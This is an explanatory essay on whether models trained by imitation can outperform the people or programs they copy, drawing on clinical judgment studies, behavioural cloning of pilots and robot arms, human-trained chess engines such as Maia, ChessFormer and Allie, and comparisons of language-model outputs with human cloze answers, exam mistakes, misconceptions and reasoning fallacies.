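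Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings worked better than modelling a typical psychologist. It removed individual quirks as well as day-to-day inconsistency, much as a chess network can combine the moves of many players. A model of the averaged ratings was slightly less accurate than the ratings themselves, because it had little random error left to remove and lost some useful knowledge. Neither method came close to a regression fitted to the diagnoses, which reached 0.46. Modelling a typical psychologist closed about a sixth of the gap between the psychologist's 0.28 and the regression's 0.46. The rest of the gap came from giving the scores the wrong weights.

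### Five decades of comparisons

Goldberg studied one kind of diagnosis, while Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results for 259 judgment tasks from 78 works, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. Average accuracy was 0.55 for people and 0.64 for the models of them. On average, the models were more accurate in every category of task, and for experts as well as novices. The 2008 version of the paper covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks.

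The models' advantage was larger when the outcome was more predictable and the judges were less consistent, as the equation implies. Karelaia and Hogarth note that this agrees with earlier work, including Colin Camerer's *General conditions for the success of bootstrapping models* (1981). The advantage was smaller when the judges had more expertise or had to find the cues for themselves. C averaged 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices, so a model of an expert probably leaves out more useful knowledge than a model of a novice.

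The figure of 0.64 somewhat overstates the models' accuracy. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated it as G × R_e from the judgments used to fit the models, and they point out that a real test needs new cases. Goldberg's data suggest that the difference can be large when the models are fitted to few cases. At one hospital with 200 patients, all 29 models beat the psychologists they were based on when he fitted them to every case. When he fitted them to about 33 patients and tested them on the others, they beat the psychologists only 62% of the time. The people in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection made 88 judgments each on average, so some of the models' apparent lead would probably disappear on new cases.

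### The clean-up effect

Around 1990, Donald Michie and his colleagues began to use behavioural cloning, a term that Michie coined, to copy skills that people can't put into words. Their programs learned rules from recordings of skilled people, first balancing a pole on a moving cart and then flying a simulated aircraft. *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) describes the flying task in detail.

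Three people each flew the same route 30 times, from take-off to landing, which produced about 90,000 recorded events. For each person, a program built decision trees, branching sets of yes-or-no questions about things like airspeed and altitude. Each of four controls had a separate tree for each of the flight's seven stages. The researchers then removed branches that did little to predict the person's actions.

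The resulting autopilot flew very smoothly. Sammut's explanation is that any pilot's log contains many unnecessary actions, some from inconsistency and some to correct lapses of attention, and that pruning removed the rules that described them. The pole-balancing study had found the same thing, which the researchers called the clean-up effect.

The pilots' clones were built only from the pilots' actions, but unlike Goldberg's models, they were also selected for success at the task. The researchers kept pruning the tree until the autopilot could no longer control the plane in the simulator, then used the smallest tree that still worked.

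Sammut reports similar results in other tasks. Tanja Urbančič and Ivan Bratko cloned people operating a simulated container crane, and one clone outperformed its trainer. A clone of a person who assigned workers in a telephone factory did at least as well as that person over 25 simulated shifts. But in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, Bratko (1997) says that researchers had seen the clean-up effect "occasionally" in every task they had tried, and that nobody could count on getting a working clone from a given set of recordings.

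A clone can also succeed without behaving much like its demonstrator. Two of Bratko's students learned to balance the pole, then spent about a week trying to write their method as a program. None of their programs worked. A learning program given two ten-second recordings of one student produced several working controllers. The one Bratko examined reversed the direction of its push about five times as often as the student.

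The clones' main weakness was that a disturbance or a small change in the starting conditions could make them fail. In calm air, a pilot who has reached the right height and heading has nothing to correct, so the recording contains few examples of recovery. Sammut cites later work by Arentz, who added random disturbances to the simulator and obtained much more robust clones. A clone trained on recordings without mishaps can therefore be worse, because it has no examples of recovery to learn from.

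### When the average hits the obstacle

Averaging helped Goldberg's models because one psychologist's ratings of a profile vary around a single value. It can fail in control tasks, where a bad action may lie between several good ones. If half the demonstrators steer a robot one metre to the left of a box and half steer it one metre to the right, a model that minimizes squared error will steer straight at the box. That path is one metre off from every demonstration, so its average squared error is 1. Always going left would match half the demonstrations exactly but be two metres off from the rest, for an average of 2.

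This matters in practice because engineers often train robots to produce a single action with this kind of loss, as Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2026) note in *SynIL*. A model that learns the whole distribution of actions can avoid the box by choosing the most common action. Sampling also works if the robot keeps to the side it picks first.

Choosing the most common action also has risks when actions vary continuously. If three in ten demonstrators stop in front of the box and the other seven pass it at widely different distances, stopping is the most common single action, even though most of them get past.

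Sammut and his colleagues avoided part of the problem by training a separate autopilot for each pilot. Some pilots hold a steady height with the throttle and others with the elevators, and a blend of the two methods might not work. The autopilots' decision trees also chose among a few discrete settings instead of averaging them.

### Mixed demonstrations in robotics

Behavioural cloning is now a standard way to train robots, usually with neural networks instead of decision trees. Large collections of demonstrations tend to include people with very different levels of skill. Tanaka and colleagues used recordings of six people with varying experience, who each controlled a simulated robot arm 50 times per task. Plain cloning succeeded in 57% of attempts at a task with a can and 24% of attempts at a harder task with a square part.

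Tanaka and colleagues then tried to estimate which parts of the recordings were good. Skilled movements tend to be well coordinated, so a few patterns can describe how all the joints move together. They scored each short stretch of movement for this coordination, with a small bonus for variety so that standing still would not score highest. They converted the scores into rewards for individual actions and used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from existing recordings without further practice. Success rates rose to 94% and 49%.

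The training method is a form of cloning that weights each recorded action by e^(βA), where A is an estimate of how much better the action is than the usual one in that situation. At β = 0, all actions count equally, as in plain cloning. Tanaka and colleagues used β = 3, so an action with an A of 0.5 counts about 4.5 times as much as an average one. A higher β concentrates probability on fewer actions, as a lower temperature does, but it favours actions with high estimated quality. It can therefore make a rare good action more likely.

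It is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing copied mistakes. Plain cloning may also have failed because it blended six people's styles, and Tanaka and colleagues do not report how often those people succeeded. They also adjusted the bonus for variety by hand to match the true rewards in a separate set of tasks, which gave the method some outside information. They acknowledge that repeated failures can be well coordinated and that successful recoveries can look messy.

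Their tests on a simulated one-legged robot show the effect of mixed data more clearly. The demonstrators were other programs at different stages of training. Plain cloning scored 54 when all of them were mediocre and 51 when the data also included expert ones, so the better examples did not help. Using the quality scores raised the result to 81 on the mixed data but lowered it to 47 on the uniformly mediocre data, presumably because those demonstrators differed little in quality.

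Another approach is to improve the demonstrations before cloning them. In *OneDemo*, Qian, Hu and colleagues (2026) started with one successful demonstration of each task and used reinforcement learning to adapt it to new object positions, rewarding only task completion. They then trained ordinary cloned policies on the adapted demonstrations. Across nine tasks, most of which needed two coordinated arms or hands, these policies succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 76.3% for policies trained on the same amount of data from an earlier method of generating demonstrations. The two datasets may differ in variety and smoothness as well as in errors, but plain cloning was nearly perfect here when the examples came from a process that rewarded only success.

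## Chess models trained on human games

Chess games, unlike most robot demonstrations, come with a reliable measure of how good the player was. Every regular player on a chess website has a rating, and computer engines, which play far better than any human, can grade each move. Researchers can therefore check whether a model trained on human games is weaker than the people it copied, equal to them or stronger.

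### How ratings work

A rating is a number that predicts results. When one player's rating is d points above another's, the Elo system expects the stronger player to take

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the points, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points means 64%, 200 points means 76% and 400 points means 91%. All the models in this section learned chess from games on Lichess, a free website that uses a refinement called Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

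Chess ratings are only comparable within one pool of players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reported that the average rating on Lichess was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

Researchers calculate a program's performance rating from a batch of games by taking the average rating of its opponents and adding or subtracting the rating gap that corresponds to its score. A program that scores 50% against 1500-rated players has a performance rating of 1500, and one that scores 76% has a rating of about 1700.

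### Maia and the committee explanation

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from the 1100s to the 1900s, to predict the human's next move and, separately, the chance that the player to move would win. Most chess programs search, trying out moves and replies before choosing. Maia doesn't search, and plays the move its network gives the highest probability, which is greedy decoding with a whole move as the token.

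The networks predict the human move a little more than half of the time when the player's rating is near the band each network was trained on. Among the versions the researchers tested, the chess engine Leela predicted at most 46% of human moves and Stockfish at most 41%.

Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues write in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every Maia plays above the rating band it learned from. They compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, who "average out their idiosyncratic mistakes". Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, later tested Maia against people on Lichess, pairing each opponent with the Maia closest in rating. Maia's performance rating was 1251 against players rated around 1100, and 2138 against players rated around 2500, for whom the closest network is Maia 1900.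 These figures are roughly 100 and 190 points above the middle of the two networks' training bands.

Maia's prediction scores also fit the committee explanation. Most of the networks best predict players slightly above their training band. For example, Maia 1100 does best on players in the 1200s, and Maia 1300 on players in the 1400s. But good moves are easier to predict than bad ones, so stronger players may simply be more predictable.

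Combining many players' choices removes only the mistakes they don't share. Even when a human makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away a queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. In one position that Anderson and colleagues show, only the networks for players rated below about 1500 choose a tempting but wrong pawn move.

Much of the difference between weak and strong players seems to come from mistakes that weak players share. If 1100-rated players differed from 1900-rated players only in making more random errors, removing those errors would make Maia 1100 play about as well as Maia 1900. The two networks choose the same move in 65% of positions, but their performance ratings suggest that they are nearly 900 points apart.

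### The proof about averages

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the committee idea into mathematics. They imagine k demonstrators who face the same positions and contribute equal shares of an unlimited dataset. In position x, demonstrator i chooses move y with probability f_i(y|x). Cross-entropy training makes the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, which here are the average over the demonstrators:

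f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ_i f_i(y|x).

Each move has a reward r(x, y), such as the chance of winning after it. A player's score R is the average reward over all positions, with each move weighted by how often the player chooses it. A weighted sum of this kind has a simple property: the score of the averaged player is the average of the players' scores. So

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ_i R(f_i) ≤ max_i R(f_i).

An imitator that samples at temperature 1 does exactly as well as its demonstrators do on average, so it can never beat the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call it "transcendence" when a model scores higher than its best demonstrator.

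The argument fails at low temperatures, because always making the most common move is not a weighted average of what the players do. As the temperature falls towards 0, the model's average reward approaches that of always making the most common move. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that the model beats its best demonstrator at every temperature below some point if and only if that reward is higher than the best demonstrator's.

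Two of their examples meet this condition. In the first, a single demonstrator usually makes the best move but sometimes picks a move at random. If the demonstrator picks at random 30% of the time from 30 legal moves, the best move has a probability of 71% and every other move 1%. At a low enough temperature, the model always makes the best move.

Suppose, as a second example, that five specialists each play perfectly in a different fifth of positions and at random in the rest. Each finds the best move about 23% of the time overall, and so does an imitator at temperature 1. But in any given position, one player knows the best move and the other four choose at random, so the best move has a probability of 22.7% and each of the others 2.7%. The most common move is therefore always the best one.

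Both examples assume that mistakes are random, unlike the shared one in the bat-and-ball puzzle.

The limit at temperature 1 also depends on the assumption that all demonstrators appear equally often in every position. If an opening expert contributed only openings and an endgame expert only endgames, a model could beat both at temperature 1 by copying each expert in their own phase of the game. A sequel explores this case with an artificial knowledge graph.

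The proof considers one move at a time, but a game is a series of moves. Suppose that winning takes two good moves, and that Ann always gets only the first right and Ben only the second. Both lose every game. An imitator that copied one of them at random for each move would win a quarter of its games. A model that receives all the earlier moves would still lose every game, because after a good first move the player must be Ann, and the model would predict her bad second move. In general, a perfect imitator with the full record produces whole games in the same proportions as its demonstrators, so its average result is the same as theirs.

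The formula for temperature in *Transcendence* is unusual. Instead of using the standard formula, which raises the probabilities to the power 1/T, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues put them straight into the softmax function:

e^(q_y/T) / Σ_z e^(q_z/T),

where q_y is the probability of move y. At T = 1, this does not leave the distribution as it was. In the example with 30 legal moves, it would cut the best move from 71% to about 6%. The proofs survive, because both formulas select the most probable move as T approaches 0 and the result about averages concerns the learned probabilities directly. The experiments appear to use the standard formula, since the paper describes a temperature of 1 as the original distribution.

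### ChessFormer's results

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained three versions of a language model called ChessFormer, each with 50 million parameters. The first learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The model reads and writes games as text, one character at a time, and never receives the rules or a picture of the board. If it fails to produce a legal move in five attempts, it loses.

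Each model played 300 games against Stockfish at three weakened levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500, although the paper also gives about 1450 for the 1000 model. The 1500 model did not outperform the players whose games it was trained on.

The next table shows how the 1000 model's moves changed with temperature. The positions come from 100 games that it played at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest of the three Stockfish levels. A stronger setting of Stockfish graded the moves.

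| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Engine's first choice | In its top three | In its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points per move. Games lasted 38 moves on average, so small gains could add up. Most positions changed little, but a few improved by more than five points. One would expect this pattern if weak players mostly make reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

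Even at 0.001, about 70% of the model's moves were not the engine's first choice. Some were nearly as good, but others must be mistakes that many players rated below 1000 make, or the model's own errors.

The model's own errors complicate the comparison between temperatures. At temperature 1, the model may pick an unlikely character and produce a move that no human would have made. A low temperature removes these errors as well as the ones copied from humans. It also only approximates choosing the most common human move, because the model picks one character at a time.

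ChessFormer's rating may be somewhat too high. Maia 1100 also plays its most probable move and learned from stronger players than the 1000 model did, yet its performance rating against people of similar strength was only 1251. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues rated ChessFormer through games against Stockfish, which they had rated through games against Maia bots, and results between programs may not carry over to people. If the true ratings were 200 points lower, the 1000 model would still be well above the players it learned from, but the 1300 model would not.

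### Why the 1500 model did not improve

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the 1500 model's failure to a lack of variety in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. To check, they measured how evenly people's moves were spread over the legal options in positions that occurred often. Variety was greatest in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500.

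The researchers also ran a simpler experiment in which five artificial demonstrators classified random points, each using a noisy copy of the correct rule. A model trained on their answers was more accurate than the best demonstrator when the noise was large and the sampling temperature was low.

The chess evidence is more limited. It comes from three models, and the measure of variety covers only common positions, mostly from openings and endgames. The measure also counts disagreement between equally good moves, where voting cannot improve play.

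Another possibility is that 1500 was close to the limit for a network of this size that isn't given the board position. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a very similar network of 50 million parameters on 16 million Lichess games with an average rating of 1690. It won 64% of its games against a version of Stockfish that Karvonen puts at roughly 1300, which implies a rating of about 1400, below the average of the players it was trained on. All three ChessFormers may have hit the same limit, which would also explain why the 1000 and 1300 models ended up so close in strength. Training a larger network on the games capped at 1500 would help distinguish the two explanations.

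### Inferring a player's skill from the game

Neither ChessFormer nor Karvonen's model receives the players' ratings, but the moves give clues to how strong the players are. A model that uses these clues can predict the next move better, since a player who has already given away two pieces is likely to give away a third.

Karvonen tested whether a chess model had learned to estimate players' skill by using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. Between moves 25 and 35, the probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same method reached 69.3% on a network with random weights, so the moves alone account for part of the result. The 21-point difference suggests that training taught the model to estimate skill.

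The estimate also affects how well the model plays. Karvonen recorded the network's average activity in 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, took the difference, and added it to the network while it played. In normal games against Stockfish, this raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting the difference cut it to 11.9%. When each game began with 20 random moves, adding the difference raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

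Karvonen suggests that after random moves, the model predicts what weak players would do next. The model may also have played worse because the positions were unfamiliar, but adding the skill signal would not obviously fix that. If Karvonen is right, the model played badly partly because it was accurately imitating weak players. A lower temperature could not fix this, because it would only select the move weak players make most often.

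### Allie and the value of search

Allie, a chess model by Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, has 355 million parameters and was trained on 91 million fast games. Every game in the training data starts with the two players' ratings, so Allie does not have to infer their skill, and users can ask for moves typical of any level. The model represents each move as one token and predicts the next move, how long a human would think and who will win.

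In an online study, 2,412 people played 7,483 games against Maia and four versions of Allie. The table lists the performance ratings of three of the Allie versions.

| How Allie chose its moves | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1, set to the opponent's rating | 1134 | 2136 |
| Most probable move, set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Adaptive search, set to the opponent's rating | 1196 | 2528 |

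Each figure probably rests on a couple of hundred games, so differences of a few dozen points mean little.

When Allie sampled its moves at temperature 1, it achieved a rating close to 1100 against 1100-rated players, as the proof about averages predicts. Against 2500-rated players, its rating was 364 points below theirs, which means a score of about 11%. The proof assumes that the model has learned perfectly how often players choose each move, and Allie had not done so for strong players. One opponent rated 2038 complained that a lost piece "seemed to come out of nowhere".

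Choosing the most probable move raised the rating against strong players by 124 points, about a third of the shortfall. Against the weaker group, this version was much stronger than sampling because it always imitated 2500-rated players. The figure of 1799 means that it beat those players almost every time, and nearly perfect results cannot be used to measure how much stronger a program is.

Temperature changes the gaps between the moves' probabilities but not their order. Suppose taking a pawn has a probability of 60% and a quiet move has 5%, but taking the pawn loses the queen two moves later. Any temperature below 1 makes the capture more likely relative to the quiet move. To avoid the capture, the model needs information about what happens next in this particular game.

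Search provides that information. Starting from the current position, the program follows a promising move, a likely reply and so on. It then uses its prediction of the winner to evaluate the position it has reached, and repeats this many times. In Allie's case, the method approximately chooses the probabilities π that maximize

Σ_a π(a)Q(a) − λ·KL(π‖p),

where p(a) is the original probability of move a, Q(a) is the result that the search expects from it, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes moving away from human play. The solution makes π(a) proportional to p(a)·e^(Q(a)/λ). Suppose that Q is −0.5 for the capture and +0.3 for the quiet move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. With λ = 0.2, the capture goes from 12 times as likely as the quiet move to less than a quarter as likely. This is the same kind of exponential weighting that Tanaka and colleagues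 applied to robot demonstrations.

The adaptive version searches longer where it predicts that a human would think longer. A version that did the same average amount of search but spread it evenly over all moves reached only 2318 against 2500-rated players. Concentrating the search on difficult moments therefore seems to add about 200 points.

Allie learned only from human games, but it has two things that a pure imitator lacks. It learned to predict who won, which gave it a signal about which positions are good, and its search uses the rules of chess to work out where each move leads.

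Adaptive search slightly increased how often Allie's most probable move matched the human's, from 55.7% to 55.9%, with the gain at ratings of 2300 and above. By contrast, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that a small amount of search made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. The penalty for departing from human play probably explains some of the difference. The strength of the players also matters, because experts calculate ahead and a model that can't will miss moves that depend on calculation.

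### Maia-2 and the moves it does not play

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced Maia's nine networks with a single network that has 11 skill settings. In about 22% of the positions tested, the network predicts a wrong move at the lower settings, then the best move at every setting above a certain level. Its weights are the same at every setting, which raises the question of whether it still represents the better move internally when it predicts a worse one.

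In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) argue that a chess model set to play at a low skill level still encodes much of the relevant knowledge. They trained probes to detect 172 facts about the board, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces or whether the piece on a given square lacks enough defenders. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly varied between skill settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest.

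To try to recover the better moves, the researchers then retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a choice of move. On new positions of the same kind, best-move accuracy for settings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

The choice of positions limits what this result shows. The test included only positions in which the model already finds the best move at the highest skill setting and makes a serious blunder at the lowest. This selection guarantees that the weights can produce the right move and that the starting accuracy is poor. It does not determine whether the information is still present inside the network when the skill setting is low, which was the open question.

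The new output layers also received the correct moves during training, along with a less obvious hint. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate layer for each of 71 board facts. For the fact that an enemy piece on e5 was undefended, they kept only positions in which the best move dealt with that piece, so the layer could do well by learning to capture on e5. On positions chosen for other facts, the new layers did worse than the original one at all but the lowest settings. Someone would already have to know which threat mattered to pick the right layer, and recognizing that is a large part of playing well.

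One of their checks answers part of this objection. When they trained the layers only on activity from the highest setting, accuracy below 1200 still reached 80.0%, so activity at the low and high settings must be similar enough for the same layers to work on both. But these layers had the same hint about which threat to address. A useful control would be to retrain the output layer of the original Maia 1100, which never learned from strong players. If its accuracy rose just as much, the experiment would mostly be measuring what the new layer had learned. Such controls matter because a probe reached 69.3% even on Karvonen's random network.

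In a second experiment, Jiao and colleagues amplified internal features associated with each board fact, leaving the output layer unchanged. Accuracy at ratings below 1200 rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features. They still chose which fact to emphasize and tuned the strength of the amplification on similar positions. But they didn't teach the model the correct moves, so this is better evidence that it had represented the threat and given it too little weight.

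The probes cover only facts visible on the current board. In their 2024 paper, Tang and colleagues had also probed Maia-2 for Stockfish's evaluation of a position, a measure of which side stands better. This evaluation was harder to read at low settings than at high ones, while simple facts, such as whether a player can capture the queen, were equally easy to read at every setting. The two studies suggest that a low setting leaves the model's representation of the pieces and threats intact but weakens its assessment of what they are worth.

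A model's mistakes may reflect the skill level it is imitating rather than the limit of its abilities. Jiao and colleagues point out that testing a model under only one setting can understate what it can do. They do not claim that language models work the same way or that Maia-2 is hiding anything.

### Predicting moves and matching blunder rates

Predictions of human moves have continued to improve. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, whose architecture is unrelated to the similarly named ChessFormer. On the test positions that Allie's creators assembled, Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of human moves, compared with 55.9% for Allie with search and 52.0% for Maia-2. No model could get close to 100%, because people choose different moves in the same position, and even the same player may choose differently on another day.

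These scores count only a model's most probable move, so they don't show whether it makes mistakes as often as people do. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, tested this by sampling moves at temperature 1 in 183,426 positions where the player was short of time. Where time trouble was most severe, people blundered in 11.6% of positions, and a model that received the clock times blundered in 11.4%.

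A matching model without clock information blundered in only 9.5% of the same positions. Overall, its moves were slightly worse than people's when the players had plenty of time and clearly better when they were about to run out, because it had learned one set of move frequencies for both situations.

Users can also reduce copied mistakes by changing the clock input, without changing the temperature. When Dziwniel and Lu took positions where players were in severe time trouble and changed the first model's input to show plenty of time, its blunder rate fell from 11.4% to 9.0%. Their larger model also predicts moves better than Maia-3, by 0.4 percentage points under Maia-3's test conditions and by almost 5 points when players have very little time left.

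## Questions people get wrong: model answers compared with human answers

Chess websites record millions of human moves, so researchers can easily compare a model's predictions with what players did. Most other mistakes aren't recorded this way. To find out whether a language model has learned how often people give a particular answer, researchers usually have to ask many people the same question and compare the share who gave each answer with the probability the model assigns to it.

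The models' numbers agree only loosely with the human numbers, even when the task is to predict the next word. The two would match if training worked perfectly and the people who answered were like the people who wrote the training text.

### Guessing the next word

In a fill-in-the-word test, or cloze test, people read the start of a sentence and supply the next word. In *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024) compared people's answers with the predictions of several models, including Pythia, a family of base models. They used 3,085 sentence openings, each with at least 100 human answers. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common answer was "hive", followed by "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". A small Pythia model with 160 million parameters ranked people's most common answer first for only 28% of the openings.

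*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) tested Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on the same sentences. The best model's probabilities correlated at 0.49 with the shares of people who gave each answer. When 75% of people gave a word, its model probability was only about 25%. The match was better for answers that hardly anyone gave and answers that everyone gave.

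Sampling from this model at temperature 1 would therefore produce the popular answers too rarely. A lower temperature could help, but only where the model ranks the answers in the same order as people do.

Some of the gap arises because people fill in a blank differently from how they write a sentence. A writer who has written "encountering a" may continue with "new" or "black" and put the noun later. People who fill in a blank usually try to finish the sentence, and all five of their most common answers do so. The 160-million-parameter model had "new" among its top five guesses, and GPT-2 had "black" and "bad". Jacobs and Grobol tried to correct for this by counting only words that people had given and rescaling the model's probabilities to add up to one. The model's probabilities were still too low for most words and, if anything, slightly too high for the most popular ones.

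Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, point out that the human data also have a limit, which is their low resolution. With 100 answers per sentence, a word that one person in 500 would choose usually doesn't appear at all, just like a word that nobody would choose. This matters only for rare words. If 75 out of 100 people give the same answer, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, far too small to explain a model probability of 25%.

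Much of the rest is probably the models' own error. Small models rely heavily on short, familiar sequences of words. Jacobs and Grobol compared the models' rankings with those of a simple program that counts sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia. The correlation was 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters, 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion and 0.18 for people's answers. Larger models also matched people better. The largest model in the study is tiny by current standards, so newer base models may match them more closely still.

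### A language with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so cloze tests can't establish how accurately a model has learned the text it trained on. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues avoided this problem by using an artificial language made up of the numbers from zero to two million written out in words, such as "one hundred and nine". They drew numbers from a distribution they had chosen, trained a small model from scratch on the sample, and compared the model's probabilities with the true ones.

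The model learned many distributions accurately, including one that rose steadily and one that clustered around a middle value. It also learned a wave that repeated every ten numbers, because the last word of a number shows where it falls in the cycle. But when the probability depended on whether a number was divisible by three, which the last few words don't show, the model settled on an approximation that missed the pattern. It also gave too much probability to numbers such as "one", which appear inside many longer numbers.

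Human error rates can depend on properties that are just as hard to detect. Suppose people usually get a multiplication problem right unless it involves carrying. A model that can't tell which problems involve carrying will learn one average error rate for all of them. It will then be wrong as often as people are overall, but not on the same problems.

### Which questions, and which wrong answers

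A model can match people in how often they are wrong overall, which questions they get wrong, and which wrong answers they give. Multiple-choice exams are good for testing all three, because examiners often record how many students chose each option.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) tested Qwen and Llama models of various sizes on 3,202 four-option exam questions, in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Students got 60.5% of the questions right on average. In one format, the prompt included all four options, and the model gave a probability to each letter from A to D. In the other, the prompt included only the question, and the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the wording of each option. The table shows some of the results, with each model's error rate calculated from its number of errors.

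| Model | Questions wrong (letters) | Errors that match students' most common wrong answer (letters) | The same (wording) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 56% | 51.6% | 39.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 25% | 56.5% | 41.3% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 14% | 59.3% | 42.6% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 59% | 49.2% | 38.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 39% | 51.4% | 43.1% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 23% | 54.2% | 43.7% |

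The Llama model with 8 billion parameters missed 39% of the questions, almost exactly the students' average. This is a coincidence, since nobody trained the model to do as well as these students. An equal error rate alone is therefore weak evidence of imitation.

The choice of wrong answer is more informative. A model that picked one of the three wrong options at random would match the students' most common mistake 33% of the time. A perfect imitator of the students that always gave its most probable answer would match it 100% of the time, because it would err only on questions where the students' most common answer was wrong. The largest Qwen model gets about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect imitation with letters, and about a seventh of the way with wording.

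Liu and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the wrong options with the shares of students who chose them. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.37 using the options' letters and from 0.13 to 0.18 using their wording. Even the highest accounts for only about 14% of the variation. The researchers suggest that letters work better because students also see the options side by side.

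The overlap between models' and people's wrong answers does not prove that the models copied these mistakes from people. Exam writers design wrong options to be tempting. If one option is the result of skipping the last step of a calculation, a person or model that skips that step will tend to choose it, even without having seen others make the same mistake.

Larger models made fewer human-like mistakes on these questions. The smallest Qwen model gave the students' most common wrong answer about 920 times, and the largest about 260 times. The share of errors that matched this answer rose slightly with model size, but the total number of errors fell much faster.

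### Common misconceptions

Many false beliefs are widespread in ordinary text, where a model can learn them. *TruthfulQA* (2021), by Lin, Hilton and Evans, uses 817 questions to test whether models repeat misconceptions, urban legends and similar falsehoods. A person who took the test gave true answers to 94% of the questions and informative but false answers to 6%. The best model gave informative but false answers to 42%.

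Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. This may be partly because small models gave less informative answers, and an answer that makes no claim can't be false. But larger models also did worse when they only had to choose between given answers and so could not be vague.

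We would expect this from better imitation. Suppose most people who write about a superstition repeat it. A small model may not have learned the superstition, while a large one will predict it correctly and so give a false answer. The person who took the test was trying to answer correctly rather than predict what other people would write.

The trend applies to the models of 2021. FutureAGI's *What Is TruthfulQA?* (2026), a glossary entry by a software vendor, reports that models such as GPT-5.x, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.x score above 85% on one multiple-choice version of the test. Companies now also train their models on human feedback, which can reward true answers over common ones. The questions have been public for five years, so newer models may have learned the answers. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that a model avoids misconceptions the test leaves out.

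### Logical fallacies

Models may have seen the answers to existing problems, which newly written problems avoid. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) generated 383 logic problems that invite a mistake people tend to make, and gave them to 38 models.

*Humans in Humans Out* (2023), by Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, illustrates this kind of mistake with a puzzle about cards. Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? It doesn't, because Sally could have a king in either case, but in earlier research 60% of people said that it did. The paper suggests that people treat the first statement as a question about which of the two situations they are in. They take Sally's king as the answer and stop considering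 the other situation.

A program based on this theory built the problems and predicted the fallacy in each. Richardson and colleagues then turned the problems into short stories, such as one about an alchemist studying mysterious substances, and asked each model what followed, if anything. Software checked whether the model's conclusion was logically valid and, if not, whether it was the predicted fallacy.

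On average, the models' conclusions were valid 41% of the time. Stronger models, as measured by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, were not correct more often. But the share of a model's errors that were the predicted fallacies tended to rise with its rating (rank correlation 0.36). Reversing the order of the premises, which doesn't change what logically follows from them, significantly reduced the fallacies in most models. Premise order affects people's reasoning too.

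As imitators improve, they may stop making mistakes of their own and keep the ones that people share. The slight rise in matching errors on the exam questions also fits this interpretation. Richardson and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, but they mention that stronger models may have trained on more examples of faulty human reasoning, or that later stages of training may have made the models' reasoning more alike.

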